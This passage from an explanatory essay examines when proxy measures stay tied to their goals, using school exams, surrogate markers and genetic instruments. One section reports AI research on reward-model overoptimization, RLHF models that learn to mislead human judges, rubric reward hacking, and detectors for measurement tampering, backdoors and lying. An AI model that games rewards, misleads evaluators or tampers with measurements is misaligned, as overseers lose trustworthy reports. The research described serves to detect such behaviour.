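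Without the programme schools, knowledge alone now survives, and so does knowledge with drilling. Knowledge is the only variable in both sets, so the procedure returns just that. Drilling is left out because neither setting changed the amount of it, but an evaluator could easily read the result as evidence that scores depend only on knowledge.

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of the time, then with at least 95 percent probability every variable the procedure reports is a real direct cause. The set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, so it survives at least 95 percent of the time, and when it does, any variable common to all the surviving subsets must belong to it. The procedure can still miss direct causes. For example, if the settings don't differ at all, the empty set survives and the procedure reports nothing.

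If nobody had recorded the drilling, every subset in the three-school example would fail. The analyst would know that something besides knowledge affects scores, but not what. The guarantee also mostly depends on there being no hidden variable that affects both the outcome and its causes, though Peters and colleagues discuss some exceptions. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that analysts can rarely validate this kind of causal discovery using the data at hand.

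Invariant risk minimization, a related machine-learning method, trains a model to rely on features for which the same predictor works best in every training setting. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) gives the example of detecting pneumonia in X-rays. At one hospital, high-resolution images are correlated with disease because staff use the better machine for high-risk patients. At another, there is no such correlation, so training on images from both hospitals should discourage the model from relying on resolution. The method wouldn't do this if both hospitals used their machines in the same way.

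### How small a shift a test can detect

For one programme and one suspected shift, the test can be very simple. The evaluator measures knowledge, predicts each pupil's score from it, and compares the residuals with and without the programme. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of *δ* points at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator needs about

```
pupils per group = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7·(σ/δ)²
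```

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If that is 15 points, a 6-point shift takes about 98 pupils per group. A 1-point shift takes about 3,500, because halving the shift quadruples the number of pupils.

A test that finds no shift needs the same care, because the study may have been too small to detect one. With 98 pupils per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 4.2 points either side of the estimate. Even if the estimated shift were exactly zero, drilling could still have added 4 points, as much as the programme adds through knowledge. With 3,500 pupils per group, the interval extends about 0.7 points either side. Evaluators who want to rely on invariance should decide how large a shift they could tolerate and check that the interval excludes anything larger.

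Noisy measures become a problem again in large samples. If the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.6, a programme that adds 4 points entirely through knowledge will appear to add 1.6 points some other way. A study with 3,500 pupils per group would almost certainly detect this false shift. In *Causal Characterization of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish faulty readings from real changes in what produces a variable by modelling each variable's true value as well as its recorded one. The method could do this in their experiments, but it looks for individual anomalies and doesn't solve the problem of a test that is slightly noisy for everybody.

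### Relabelling answers after optimization

A trained reward model always gives the same answer the same score, but optimization changes the answers. If the new answers are longer or more confident than those in the reward model's training data, answers of a given quality may score higher than before, in which case invariance fails even though the reward model hasn't changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that more data of the original kind may not prevent this. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to fit some answers better than others, and the best fit for the original model's answers may not be the best fit for the optimized model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences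 on the two sets of answers.

Evaluators can measure this gap by collecting fresh human judgements of the optimized answers. An early example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers optimized language models against the reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, so relabelling only those would not have revealed what happened with heavier optimization. People liked the heavily optimized summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

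The researchers also looked at ROUGE, an automatic measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. Its rankings matched people's about 57 percent of the time on summaries from models trained only on examples, but only about 50 percent, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. The second model's summaries may simply have been closer in quality and harder to rank, which makes the drop weaker evidence. But the reward models' rankings still matched people's 62 percent of the time on such summaries, so some detectable differences remained.

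Edited summaries gave some warning of where the reward model might fail. When people made small edits to improve a summary, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the improved version 82.8 percent of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1 percent). When the edits also made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version 62.6 percent of the time and people did 76.4 percent of the time. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes similar checks, such as comparing the scores of two answers that have the same content but differ in length by a factor of three or four. It recommends at least 30 pairs per feature. Thirty pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about half a standard deviation, but would often miss smaller biases.

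*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a direct test of invariance. The researchers trained a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means optimizing against a reward model. The model read a long passage, answered a two-choice question about it, and argued for its answer. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, without knowing whether the argument came from before or after RLHF. On questions that the model got wrong both times, people accepted the wrong answer 41.0 percent of the time before RLHF and 65.1 percent after it. When the researchers used a reward model based on general preferences, the rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent.

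Each question had only one wrong answer, so on these questions the model must have chosen the same answer before and after training. Its answers met the goal no better or worse than before, and only its arguments had changed. After training, the model was more likely to select evidence misleadingly or make it up. In a second experiment, on computer programs, acceptance of wrong ones rose by 18.3 percentage points. That result is harder to interpret because a program counts as wrong whether it fails one test or all of them, so some of the rise could have come from wrong programs being closer to correct.

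People can't relabel answers throughout a long training run, so more recent work mostly uses a stronger AI judge and has people check its grades. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests the judge is generally reliable, but an average over all the steps could hide an error that grew during training, which would undermine a test of whether the proxy still depends on the goal in the same way.

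Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* measures how often the judge used in training accepts a criterion that a stronger judge, from a different family of models, rejects. This share depends on both how lenient the training judge is and how many criteria the answers really fail, so it can fall just because the answers got better. For a stricter test, an evaluator could check whether the training judge accepts a growing share of the criteria that the stronger judge rejects.

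A better judge doesn't help if it applies an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat the original when strong AI judges applied the rubric, so relabelling with that rubric would have made the training look successful. But judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared answers without the rubric. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

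The relation between a benchmark and its goal can also change from one generation of models to the next. METR's reviews of AI-written code allow a rough check. Maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates for AI-written changes. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art on release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

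Even a clearly wider gap between the benchmark score and the maintainers' acceptance rate would not have shown that the relation between them had changed. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass, the gap grows from 20 to 35 points when the benchmark score rises from 40 to 70 percent. A more direct test would compare the share of *passing* changes that maintainers accept across models.

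There is better evidence that leaked answers changed the benchmark's relation to skill. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some of the tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. The models must have seen those tasks in training, though this doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result.

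### Whether a good reading arose in the usual way

Relabelling requires someone who can judge the goal, at least for a sample of answers. Some researchers have looked for a method that works on individual cases nobody can judge. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will see. The diamond normally appears on camera because it is there, but it could also appear because a thief has tampered with the cameras. The paper proposes finding an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in cases known to be clean, then checking whether the same explanation covers a new case. This requires a definition of an "anomalous mechanism". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* says that no generally accepted definition exists, and that finding one may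 be the biggest part of the problem.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing such methods. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always correct. The untrusted examples include fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. One dataset consists of short programs that may remove a diamond from a simulated vault, with measurements of the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the program swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and rewrites the code that reports the shine and description.

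The detector is never given the true labels for the untrusted examples. Roger and colleagues score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their most successful technique uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probe to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another, which tends to happen when tampering only partly succeeds, and then applied it to cases where all the measurements agree.

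The probe beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, but on two of those, which used stories and edited texts, it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. On the fourth, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no technique did much better than the baselines. That dataset most resembles a problem developers already have, and it contains no examples of partly failed tampering for the probe to learn from.

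Later results vary widely with the task. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use an unreliable shortcut when it contained another. They fitted their detectors only on easy, correctly answered questions, then tested whether the detectors could flag the shortcut on hard ones. On five kinds of arithmetic, the average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On other questions it was close to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two. Llama had never learned to use the shortcut on some of those questions, so the failures there don't count against the detectors. It had learned to use the shortcut on sentiment questions, but the average there was still only 0.53, and the best detector reached 0.74.

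EleutherAI's *MAD research update* had earlier reported an average of 0.95 on a version with only two names, Alice for correct answers and Bob for the shortcut. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were partly recognising the name. When they added more names, detection became harder on most datasets. A high score on such a benchmark can itself be a proxy that improves for the wrong reason.

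*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the best recent numbers. The method repeatedly makes small random changes to a model's weights and records how they affect its performance on each example. If a new case relies on the same internal processing as the trusted examples, its errors should rise and fall with theirs, so a weak correlation is a warning sign. The method was tested on language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave abnormally, and its AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. Against a backdoor designed to evade methods that read internal activity, it scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91.

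The method still needs examples where the evaluator trusts both the answer and the internal processing behind it. If a model has always produced its good answers by a shortcut, the method will treat the shortcut as normal. A few bad examples seem to matter less, since Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted set contained the backdoor.

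The main uncertainty is whether results for planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues applied a probing method that had detected a planted backdoor with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did no better than chance at recognising the misleading answers that their own training had produced. Keenan's method is different, so this result doesn't show that it would fail too, but it is a good reason not to expect 0.98 outside backdoor tests.

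Results for detecting lies are also uneven. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, asking each model whether it had answered truthfully. Four kinds of probe had median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91, but all four scored 0.60 to 0.64 on a model that deliberately did badly at maths. The models' own answers to that question had a median AUROC of 0.91, so probing these models was typically no better than asking them.

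Even 0.9 can be less useful than it seems if lies are rare. Suppose the scores for honest and dishonest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of honest answers. The detector catches about 57 percent of dishonest answers. If 2 percent of all answers are dishonest, only about one alarm in five is correct.

Researchers can also keep the solutions fixed and track how the model's assessment of them changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests a model on the same candidate solutions at successive stages of training, using probes to track its internal assessment of whether they are correct and whether they will earn the reward. Any change in the assessment must then come from the model. The model may just have become better at judging solutions, though, so the researchers also need to know which ones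 are correct.

### Changes that do no harm

An invariance test can fail even when a programme isn't gaming the exam. In the schools from the earlier confounding example, home support raises both knowledge and scores. A programme there that only teaches might add 2 units of knowledge per pupil. Among pupils with equal knowledge, those without the programme have more support at home on average, so pupils in the programme score 6 points lower. Invariance clearly fails, even though the programme affected scores only through knowledge.

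The failure is harmless for the programme, but it would mislead a ministry that uses the old rate to convert scores into knowledge. Home support inflated that rate to 5 points per unit, so the ministry would estimate that the programme's 4-point gain represents 0.8 units of learning instead of 2.

Sometimes the mechanism changes for the better. Suppose the programme also gives pupils a quiet exam room, so that fewer of them lose marks through distraction. At every level of knowledge, scores rise on average and vary less. The distribution has therefore changed and part of the gain is off-path, but the exam now measures knowledge more accurately. A ministry that insisted on invariance would have to reject this improvement.

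Anomaly detectors have the same limitation, because they detect unusual processing rather than mistakes. In experiments by Johnston and colleagues, the shortcut often gave the correct answer. The best detector for one model had an AUROC of 0.96 on questions where the shortcut gave a wrong answer and 0.93 where it gave the right one. An evaluator who discarded every answer the detector flagged would lose many correct ones.

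## Comparing the chosen lever with other levers

An evaluator who suspects that a programme raised scores in an unusual way can compare it with other levers. Suppose randomized trials have measured what three levers do to pupils' knowledge and to their exam scores:

| Lever | Gain in knowledge, units | Gain in score, points | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Smaller classes | 3 | 6 | 2 |
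| Optimized programme | 2 | 10 | 5 |

If levers affect scores only through knowledge, and a unit of knowledge is always worth the same number of points, the last column should be the same for every lever. Let lever *j* change the goal by *γⱼ* and the proxy by *Γⱼ*, let *β* be what a unit of the goal adds to the proxy, and let *αⱼ* be the lever's off-path effect. Then

```
Γⱼ = β·γⱼ + αⱼ        so        Γⱼ/γⱼ = β + αⱼ/γⱼ
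```

Estimates of *β* from tutoring and from smaller classes are both 2 points per unit. At that rate, the programme's 2 units account for 4 of its 10 points, and the other 6 came from something else.

This ratio test avoids several problems with earlier methods. It compares randomized groups, so home support can't distort it and random error in the knowledge test averages out. Incomplete transfer doesn't change the result either, as long as it is equally incomplete for every lever. If the knowledge test detects only three-quarters of what pupils learn, all three ratios rise by a third, but the unexplained part of the programme's gain is still 6 points.

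The ratio becomes unstable when a lever barely changes the goal. If the programme's true gain in knowledge is between 1 and 3 units, its ratio is between 3.3 and 10. For a programme of pure drilling, which adds no knowledge, the ratio is undefined. The unexplained part varies less, from 4 to 8 points, so it is usually the better figure to report.

### More levers than unknowns

The off-path effect *α* can't be estimated from a single lever, because one equation can't determine both *α* and *β*. A second lever provides a check, because if both have an *α* of zero, their estimates of *β* should differ only by chance. Economists call this an over-identification test, because there are more estimates than unknowns. One version, Cochran's *Q*, adds up the squared distances of the estimates from their weighted average, each divided by the square of that estimate's standard error. If the gains in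 score have a standard error of 1 point and the gains in knowledge are exact, *Q* is about 32 for the three levers. By chance alone, *Q* would exceed 6 only 5 percent of the time.

A high *Q* shows that the levers give different estimates of *β*, but not which levers have off-path effects. If at least half of the levers have no off-path effect, the median ratio, which is 2 here, is a reliable estimate of *β*.

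Kwon and Roth describe a version that needs only one lever. The evaluator divides pupils into subgroups and checks whether the gain in scores is proportional to the gain in knowledge across subgroups. Unlike their inequalities for full mediation, this test assumes that a unit of knowledge raises scores by the same amount in every subgroup.

### Genes as levers

Most ministries have at most a handful of well-tested levers, but epidemiologists have hundreds in the form of genetic variants. People inherit these variants more or less at random, so one that makes people slightly taller works like a small randomized trial of height. Mendelian randomization uses such variants to estimate how a trait affects health. The main concern is pleiotropy, in which a variant affects health other than through the trait.

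Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, plot each variant's effect on the outcome against its effect on the trait. Without pleiotropy, the points should lie along a line through the origin with slope *β*. Their method, MR-Egger, fits a line that can cross the vertical axis anywhere. The intercept estimates the average off-path effect, which is the effect a typical variant would have on the outcome if it left the trait unchanged.

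Suppose three school programmes teach 2, 3 and 5 units, each unit raises scores by 2 points, and each programme adds another 6 points by drilling. Scores rise by 10, 12 and 16 points, so the ratios of points to units are 5, 4 and 3.2, all above the true value of 2. But plotting the score gains against the units taught gives a straight line whose slope is the true value of a unit, 2, and whose intercept is the off-path effect, 6. The method can therefore work even when every lever has an off-path effect.

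A clearly non-zero intercept is evidence of off-path effects that push mostly in one direction. An intercept near zero is weaker evidence that there are no off-path effects, because positive and negative ones may cancel, as *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* points out.

Bowden and colleagues tried the method on two published studies. For the effect of height on lung function, 180 variants gave consistent estimates and an intercept close to zero (*p* = 0.75). For blood pressure and coronary artery disease, the estimates from 29 variants varied far more than chance would explain. In the standard analysis, each extra millimetre of systolic pressure raised the odds of disease by 5.5 percent. MR-Egger reduced this to 1.5 percent, which was indistinguishable from zero, although the intercept was not significant (*p* = 0.21). These results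 cast doubt on the variants but did not overturn the conclusion that blood pressure contributes to heart disease. It almost certainly does, and the MR-Egger estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with the trials showing this.

The intercept test also needs many levers. In simulations with 2,000 people and off-path effects that were all in the same direction, it detected those effects 6 percent of the time with three variants as levers and 94 percent of the time with 150. A ministry with three levers would therefore learn almost nothing from the intercept.

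### Levers that share an off-path channel

Suppose all three school levers come with the same exam workbook, and pupils get through more of it under the levers that teach them more. The workbook adds 3 points for every unit taught. Tutoring now raises scores by 25 points, smaller classes by 15 and the programme by 10, so every lever has a ratio of 5. *Q* and the intercept are both zero, so the evaluator will wrongly conclude that a unit of knowledge is worth 5 points and that none of the gain comes from drilling. A lever that raises scores only through knowledge, with a ratio of 2, will then look like the outlier.

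MR-Egger fails here because it assumes that a lever's off-path effect is unrelated to how strongly the lever moves the goal. *Causal inference in health and disease* gives the example of genetic variants that are used to study whether stress causes heart disease but may also affect smoking. If the variants with larger effects on stress also have larger effects on smoking, the method will attribute some of the harm from smoking to stress.

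Agreement between levers is more convincing when they have little in common. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) describes research on why children of high-income parents are more likely to found large businesses. When the researchers simply controlled for wealth, it appeared to explain 77 percent of the gap. They then looked at employees who received windfalls when their companies went public, and the figure fell to 1.4 percent. Such employees might already find it easy to raise capital, so the researchers compared the result with evidence from lottery winners, for whom the effect of money was similarly small. A lottery win and a share sale have few side effects in common, so a shared side effect probably doesn't explain the agreement.

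### Honest levers that disagree

Levers with no off-path effects can also have different ratios. Suppose the exam has many easy questions and few hard ones, so a unit of knowledge raises a weak pupil's score by 3 points and a strong pupil's by 1. Tutoring for weak pupils then has a ratio of 3, and an advanced class for strong pupils has a ratio of 1. The over-identification test will reject even though neither lever involves drilling.

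The optimized programme would still look suspicious because its ratio is 5. If a lever acts only through knowledge and lowers nobody's knowledge, its ratio is a weighted average of how many points a unit of knowledge adds to the score of each pupil it teaches. Those values are 1 and 3, so the average can't exceed 3. Evaluators can narrow the range of possible ratios further by comparing levers among pupils with similar earlier scores.

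### When the proxy comes before the goal

When the goal causes the proxy, as knowledge causes scores, an evaluator who trusts the proxy can estimate a lever's effect on the goal by dividing the lever's effect on the proxy by the goal's effect on the proxy. Chetty and Imai describe an experiment that paid Indian farmers not to burn crop residue and used satellite images as the proxy. The satellite method recognised only 53 percent of unburned plots, so the analysts divided the effect on the satellite measure by 0.53.

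A surrogate, such as tumour size, comes before the goal, so the analyst has to multiply instead, and the assumptions change. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for such surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for whether treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the final outcome. His main criterion is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, treatment makes no difference to the outcome:

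```
G ⊥ L | P
```

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. As in the joint test of Huber and colleagues, an unmeasured cause of both surrogate and outcome can break the independence even under full mediation. Researchers most need a surrogate when they haven't yet observed the outcome among the people in the trial, and without that outcome they can't check the criterion.

Few surrogates capture a whole effect, so statisticians also estimate the share that a surrogate explains:

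```
share explained = 1 − (effect among patients with equal surrogate values) / (total effect)
```

If a drug extends life by 10 months on average, and by 4 months among patients whose tumours shrank equally, the share is 60 percent. The name is misleading because the "share" can exceed 100 percent. It is 120 percent if treated patients live 2 months less than untreated patients with equal shrinkage. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* adds that the estimate is very imprecise unless the total effect is more than about four times its standard error.

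### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Consider an invented heart drug:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose heartbeat becomes regular | 40% | 80% |
| Deaths among those patients | 5% | 9% |
| Deaths among the other patients | 10% | 14% |
| Deaths overall | 8% | 10% |

The drug doubles the share of patients with a regular heartbeat, and patients with a regular heartbeat die less often whether or not they take the drug. An analyst predicting from the untreated patients would expect the drug to cut deaths to 6 percent. But the drug is also toxic, which adds 4 deaths per 100 patients whether their heartbeat is regular or irregular, so deaths rise to 10 percent. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a similar case in which a real drug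 won approval because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

The paradox can occur without a toxic side effect. Suppose a treatment raises a blood measure by 1 unit in eight patients out of ten, each of whom lives a month longer as a result. It lowers the measure by 1 unit in the other two, who each lose six months of life as a result. On average, the measure rises by 0.6 units and survival falls by 0.4 months, even though a higher reading is good for every patient.

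*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and treated patients must do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The heart drug fails the last condition. Checking that condition requires counting deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

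### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures every route to a long-term goal, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. The analyst fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the surrogates, using a dataset that contains both. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the experiment and compares the average prediction with and without the lever. If the model is linear, this means multiplying the lever's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight and adding the results. Suppose a programme raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in past records, each extra maths point is associated with $30 more in annual earnings and each extra reading point with $50 more, the predicted gain is 4 × 30 + 2 × 50 = $220 a year.

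Athey and colleagues tested the index on the Californian job-training experiment. At one site, Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They fitted the index on three other sites and used it to predict this figure from Riverside's early results. The index predicted 1.1 points from one quarter of data and 6.1 from six quarters. Averaging the effect over the first six quarters gave 11.7 points, because the programme's benefits faded later. They needed the nine-year data to know that six quarters were enough and one was not.

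The researchers also checked whether an index fitted in Riverside could predict differences between the sites. This is a harder test, because Riverside urged people to take any job while the other sites put more emphasis on training. They concluded that six quarters of data might be enough for many job-training programmes. They also proposed a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results, though their own evidence came from only four sites.

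Using several surrogates also gives some protection against gaming. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring time spent on the website reduces the error, and Athey and colleagues suggest that using several exams would do the same for teaching to the test. But they also prove that if the outcome can take any value and the lever can affect it by any amount without going through the surrogates, the surrogate data can't rule out any long-term effect, however large or harmful.

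### Checking a surrogate against past experiments

With enough completed experiments, analysts can check directly whether levers that improved the surrogate also improved the goal. Medical researchers call this trial-level surrogacy. It is stronger evidence than a correlation between the surrogate and survival among patients, because a treatment may affect the two by separate routes, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* illustrates.

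Online platforms have some of the largest records of past experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict the average of a metric over 63 days, then compared their conclusions with those from the full 63 days of data. The conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time, but a rule that never found an effect would have agreed about 79 percent of the time, because that share of the variants had no significant effect over 63 days.

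The results for variants worth launching are more informative. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79 percent were significantly positive over 63 days, and these made up 65 percent of all significantly positive variants. None was significantly harmful. However, the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so chance gains in those days raise both percentages.

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn that shared luck of this kind can create a strong relation between short- and long-term effects even in placebo experiments, where nothing changed. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

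Their paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short- and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, though they acknowledged that little systematic evidence is public. Facebook and YouTube have reported known exceptions. Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, and watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. A search that scored levers on early engagement would have picked the wrong option in both cases.

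### Levers unlike those in the record

A proxy's good record mainly supports predictions about levers similar to those that produced it. Participants at the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only within one class of experiment, and that an index learned from notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix's analysts validated a newer metric on 123 past tests, which they chose for their similarity to the future tests that the metric would inform.

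A surrogate outcome can be a poor guide to a new kind of treatment. Checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that work through the immune system, can extend life without much delaying tumour growth. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports a correlation of only 0.42 between their effects on progression-free survival, a common surrogate, and their effects on overall survival. The correlation was low because the drugs worked by a different mechanism, not because anyone was gaming the surrogate.

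An optimizer can deliberately produce a new kind of lever. One workshop participant described a platform whose past experiments show that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. To raise the 7-day figure, a team could send every user a notification on the seventh day. The past correlation was real, but none of the experiments behind it had raised engagement this way.

The same thing could happen to a ministry with records of forty programmes that teachers designed. Suppose each programme raised scores by 1 to 6 points, at about 2 points per unit of knowledge. The small off-path effects in these records reflect what teachers were willing to try, and the exam may be much easier to exploit than they discovered. A search through thousands of variations can include methods that teachers would have refused to use. Its 10-point winner also lies outside the range of the data, so the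 ministry has to assume that the old relation continues beyond 6 points.

Platforms' long-run data has a similar gap at the extremes. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Long-run records therefore contain few levers with very large effects, and especially few obviously bad ones.

Statisticians have begun to measure how far a new study could differ from past ones before a surrogate gives the wrong sign. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) estimates the risk of a wrong sign in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) checks whether a surrogate stays aligned with the outcome across a set of possible departures from past studies. The second approach requires specifying that set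 in advance, which is difficult when the lever comes from a search that may find routes nobody has imagined.

A more direct remedy is for the ministry to run several of the search's top choices alongside ordinary programmes, measure what pupils learn from each, and add the results to the record. The workshop's participants similarly concluded that even a few long-run experiments are very valuable for checking a surrogate, and that nothing fully replaces them.

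## How selection and repeated use weaken every test

Evaluators usually estimate a test's error rate by trying it on ordinary levers, but the lever they have to judge is different because it came out of a search. Suppose a ministry's search produces 10,000 variations of a school programme. In 1,000 of them, the whole gain in exam scores comes from knowledge (on-path programmes), and in the other 9,000 it comes from drilling (off-path programmes). Large gains are hard to get by teaching, so only 1 percent of the on-path programmes raise scores by 10 points or more, compared with 11 percent of the off-path ones. If the ministry keeps every programme that reaches 10 points, it keeps 10 on-path programmes and 990 off-path ones, so the on-path share falls from one in ten to one in a hundred.

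A search can also raise that share if the exam is so hard to coach for that only good teaching produces large gains, but the ministry rarely knows whether its exam is that hard to coach for.

Selection can change the test's error rates too. A drilling programme that adds 10 points may owe some of its success to tricks that work on almost any multiple-choice paper, so an audit is more likely to pass it wrongly than to pass wrongly a programme that adds 2 points. Evaluators who measured the error rate on weak programmes would then underestimate it for the ones selected.

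### What a pass is worth

Suppose the ministry now tests all 1,000 winners for off-path effects. On-path programmes pass 90 percent of the time and off-path programmes 5 percent.

```
on-path programmes that pass      10 × 0.90 = 9
off-path programmes that pass    990 × 0.05 = 49.5
on-path share of those that pass  9 / 58.5  = 15%
```

So most of the programmes that pass the test are off-path, even though it catches 95 percent of off-path programmes. A pass is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a programme is on-path by 0.90/0.05 = 18, but the odds started at 1 to 99, so they rise only to 18 to 99.

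The 1 percent starting share is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The last column below adds a second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| On-path share before testing | After passing one test | After passing two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |

The ministry could try to estimate the starting share from the overall pass rate. If 5.85 percent of the winners pass, the starting share is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1 percent. But a small error in the assumed 5 percent pass rate for off-path programmes changes this estimate a lot. If the true rate is 4 percent, the starting share is about 2 percent, and if it is 5.85 percent, none of the winners is on-path. It would be more reliable to study a random sample of winners thoroughly, though at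 a starting share of 1 percent the ministry would have to study about a hundred to expect one on-path programme.

### Two tests with the same weakness

The 77 percent in the table holds only if off-path programmes that passed the first test are no more likely than other off-path programmes to pass the second. If both tests make exactly the same mistakes, the same programmes pass both, and the on-path share stays at 15 percent however many times the ministry repeats the testing.

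Most pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20 of the 990 off-path programmes teach guessing strategies that fool every multiple-choice audit, and the other 970 each have a 3 percent chance of passing any given audit. About 49 off-path programmes pass the first audit, which is still 5 percent, so the error rate would look normal. The second audit removes nearly all of what remains of the 970 but none of the 20. That leaves about 8 on-path programmes and 21 off-path ones, an on-path share of 28 percent instead of 77. A third audit lowers the share slightly, to 27 percent, because it still wrongly rejects a tenth of the on-path programmes and there are hardly any off-path ones left that it can catch.

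The ministry would do better with a less accurate test whose errors have different causes. Suppose it follows the first audit with interviews in which pupils explain their working. The interviews wrongly pass one off-path programme in five, four times the audit's rate, but guessing strategies don't help with them. If 90 percent of on-path programmes pass, as before, the on-path share rises to about 45 percent.

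### The best of a hundred readings

Evaluators often rank levers on a held-out measure and pick the top one, instead of only passing or failing each. Random error then tends to inflate the winner's reading. Suppose 100 programmes teach nothing, and the audit measures each programme's effect with a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the 100 readings will average about 2.5 points, which is more than half of the 4 points that 2 units of real knowledge were worth in the school example.

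| Worthless programmes compared | Average of the highest reading, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of programmes, but even with 100, the average winner would easily pass the usual statistical significance test, which requires about 2 standard errors.

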